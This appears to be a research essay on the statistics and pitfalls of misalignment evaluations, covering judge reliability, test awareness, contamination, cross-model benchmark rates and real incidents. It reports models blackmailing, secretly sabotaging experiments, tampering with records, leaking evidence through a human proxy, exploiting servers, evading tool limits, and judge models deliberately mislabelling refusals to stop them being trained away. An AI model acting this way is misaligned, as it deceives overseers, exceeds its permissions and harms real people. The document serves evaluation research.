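Suppose a model takes the harmful action in 44% of runs in half of all scenarios, and never in the other half. Its average rate is 22%, but a curator who tests only one scenario will find about 44% or 0%, however many times they run it. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size,

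$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between scenarios. In this example, $\rho = 0.22^2/(0.22 \times 0.78)$, or about 0.28. Then 480 runs spread over three scenarios are worth only about 10 independent runs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, ran each of 35 office scenarios 25 times per model. With the same $\rho$, those 875 runs would be worth about 113. New scenarios therefore add much more information than further runs of the old ones.

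Comparing two models on the same scenarios is less demanding, since a scenario that elicits misbehavior from one model often elicits it from the other. The curator can compute the change within each scenario and base the interval on those changes. But most of Anthropic's experiments used only three honeypot scenarios, which would give three changes.

Training is random too, so two models trained on identical data with different seeds can have different misalignment rates. For an average difference $\bar d$ over $k$ seeds, with standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval is

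$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The multiplier $t$ is 4.30 for three seeds and 2.26 for ten, because three values give a poorer estimate of $s$. Epifano's interval for correction against deletion, from 1.5 to 13.2 points, implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. With the same standard deviation, ten seeds would have narrowed the interval from about ±5.9 to ±1.7 points.

Another of Epifano's comparisons shows how much results can vary between sets of three seeds. In the first set, adding correct answers to new medical prompts left the misalignment rate 3.7 points higher than correcting the original rows did. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good, was 0.010. A second set gave a larger difference, 6.6 points, but results varied so much across its seeds that the p-value rose to 0.11. A curator who ran only one set would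 have been too confident with the first or might have dismissed a real effect with the second.

### Checking the judge

An LLM judge adds errors of its own. Researchers often measure its agreement with a person using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the two agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The correction matters when failures are rare. If two raters each label a random 10% of runs as misaligned, they agree 82% of the time. An agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.44.

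In AM-Bench, a human expert labelled 105 responses without seeing the labels from the judge, GPT-5 mini. Kappa between the expert and the judge was 0.79 for whether the agent misbehaved and 0.68 for the quality of its reasoning. On misbehaviour, the judge often treated neutral phrases as malicious. Epifano found a higher kappa, 0.90, between two judge models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-4o, but language models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with people. The two models still disagreed on a close result, where only GPT-4o's scores showed a clear benefit from deleting a quarter of the bad rows.

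Small error rates can distort low misalignment rates badly. If $r$ is the true rate, $s$ the share of harmful runs that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake, the reported rate is

$$r_{\text{reported}} = s\,r + f(1-r)$$

With $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 2%, a true drop in the failure rate from 3% to 1% would appear as a drop from 4.6% to 2.9%. When failures are this rare, a person can read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the others. They should do this for the models trained on each version of the data, because an edit that changes a model's style may also change how often the judge is wrong.

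A judge can also give a wrong label on purpose. Lynch and colleagues gave judge models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly chose "compliant" 86% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 74% of the time. When the prompt said developers would use the transcripts labeled "compliant" for this training instead, the error rates fell to 17% and 3%. In some of their written reasoning, the judges acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label to keep it from being trained away.

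Models from other companies made far fewer such errors (GPT-5.5's rate was 11%), but the researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so other judges might make similar errors on other topics. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7%, but the model then returned no valid label in 76% of calls. An explicit option to decline also helped, though Sonnet 4.6 still gave a wrong label 27% of the time.

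This matters for safety data because curators use judges both to filter training examples and to measure the result. It is safer to omit the labels' intended use from the judge's prompt, define each label strictly, and include some transcripts with known labels as a check.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Within each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, the newest model did best.

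Questioning models about whether they are being tested measures what they can recognise when asked, but they may not consider the question while working. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a 2026 study of 37 open models, found that recognising a test and behaving differently because of it don't always go together. A model's failure to mention a test is also weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7.

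The most direct evidence that recognition affects honeypot results is Lynch and colleagues' finding that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two released models that Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots. According to Li and colleagues, its system card reports that the share of test runs in which it mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Honeypot training may therefore have taught the model to recognise honeypots, though other parts of its training could have too. Recognition probably doesn't explain most of the improvement over Claude Opus 4, whose blackmail rates were far above 7%.

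A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave well in it. In 12 of its 20 runs of the laboratory sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered with the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to interpret.

A curator should therefore measure recognition before and after the edit, and be suspicious of an improvement that comes with a large rise in recognition. Both sets of transcripts in this comparison should come from the same model, because Li and colleagues found that every model they tested judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Among transcripts of real use, the model that wrote the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in its scores.

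### Keeping the test separate from the training data

Training on scenarios built like the test makes the score less informative about how the model behaves elsewhere. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on synthetic honeypots lowered the honeypot rate but did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. After such training, the test no longer detects the model's problems, even though most of them remain.

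Repeated use of one test causes a milder version of the same problem, even if no test scenario enters the training data. Suppose a curator tries seven temporary instructions, each with a true misalignment rate of 5%, and runs each model 300 times. By luck alone, the best of the seven will show a rate of about 3.3% on average. Curators can avoid this bias by choosing the dataset with one set of scenarios and reporting the result from another set, used only once.

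Published tests can also end up in pretraining data. Kutasov and colleagues used models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario, so the pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of it. Newer models' data may include them, which makes those models' scores on the original scenario harder to interpret.

### Current rates across models

AM-Bench offers a broader test than the three original honeypots. Its agents do ordinary work in seven fields, including finance, healthcare and law, with simulated email and other tools. As the agent works, it discovers a threat, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of its data access, and an opportunity to respond dishonestly. The scenarios avoid the artificial urgency of the blackmail test. Zhang and colleagues also removed the threat, the opportunity or both. These are the misalignment rates, averaged over all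 35 scenarios:

| Model | Neither | Opportunity only | Threat only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7% | 35.1% | 14.1% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3% | 31.2% | 9.5% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8% | 20.2% | 5.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5% | 18.1% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
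| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

In the "neither" column, the control with no threat and no opportunity, the judge flagged at most 1.3% of runs, so false alarms can't explain the high rates in the last column. The "opportunity only" column shows that many models misbehaved without being threatened. Training data that covers only shutdown threats would miss these cases.

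Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero in the original test but misbehaved in 7% of AM-Bench runs. Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in about 2 of 875 runs. The drop is consistent with Anthropic's account of better safety training, but the two releases differ in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues also didn't score how well the agents did their assigned tasks, so AM-Bench needs to be run alongside a test of ordinary competence.

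### What a perfect score leaves open

Kutasov and colleagues themselves caution that Claude Opus 4.5's 0% describes the tests they ran and doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues went looking for failures elsewhere in the summer of 2026, using an automated auditor to simulate deployments. Besides the laboratory experiment, they tested a scenario in which the founder of a failing company wants help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors, and one in which an agent believes its company has published a misleading safety claim and could leak the evidence. Four of the AM-Bench models went through all three scenarios:

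| Model | AM-Bench rate | Interfered with the experiment | Tampered with company records | Leaked the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 5 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

A low rate of misbehavior on one kind of test doesn't predict the rate on another. Sonnet 4.6 has an almost perfect score on AM-Bench, yet it interfered with the experiment without permission in more than half of its runs. It told the team each time, whereas 11 of Gemini's 19 interventions were secret. GPT-5.5 rarely misbehaved to protect itself but often altered records when a user asked. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these counts exaggerate how often they would happen in normal use.

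Some failures are also hard to count. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't leak the evidence directly, so it gave a frightened junior employee the files, told her which outside channels she could use and drafted the message she posted. The judge's definition of a leak excludes this, because a person sent the message. Each step looked fairly reasonable on its own, and the researchers had no reliable automated way to score the pattern.

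Other failures have involved real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions on data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

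Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). It had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on the blackmail test, but that test measures whether a model will harm someone to protect itself or its goal, and nothing threatened the model during this ordinary assignment. A suitable test would check whether the model stops before submitting a form that real people will act on.

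More serious cases came from cybersecurity tests that ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. The instructions in those tests described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

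Anthropic's search for these cases also shows how incomplete a count of incidents can be. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four because it missed a set of tests with internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of such access, and found no other case as serious. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a failure rate, because the vast majority of those transcripts showed no sign that the model could have reached an outside system.
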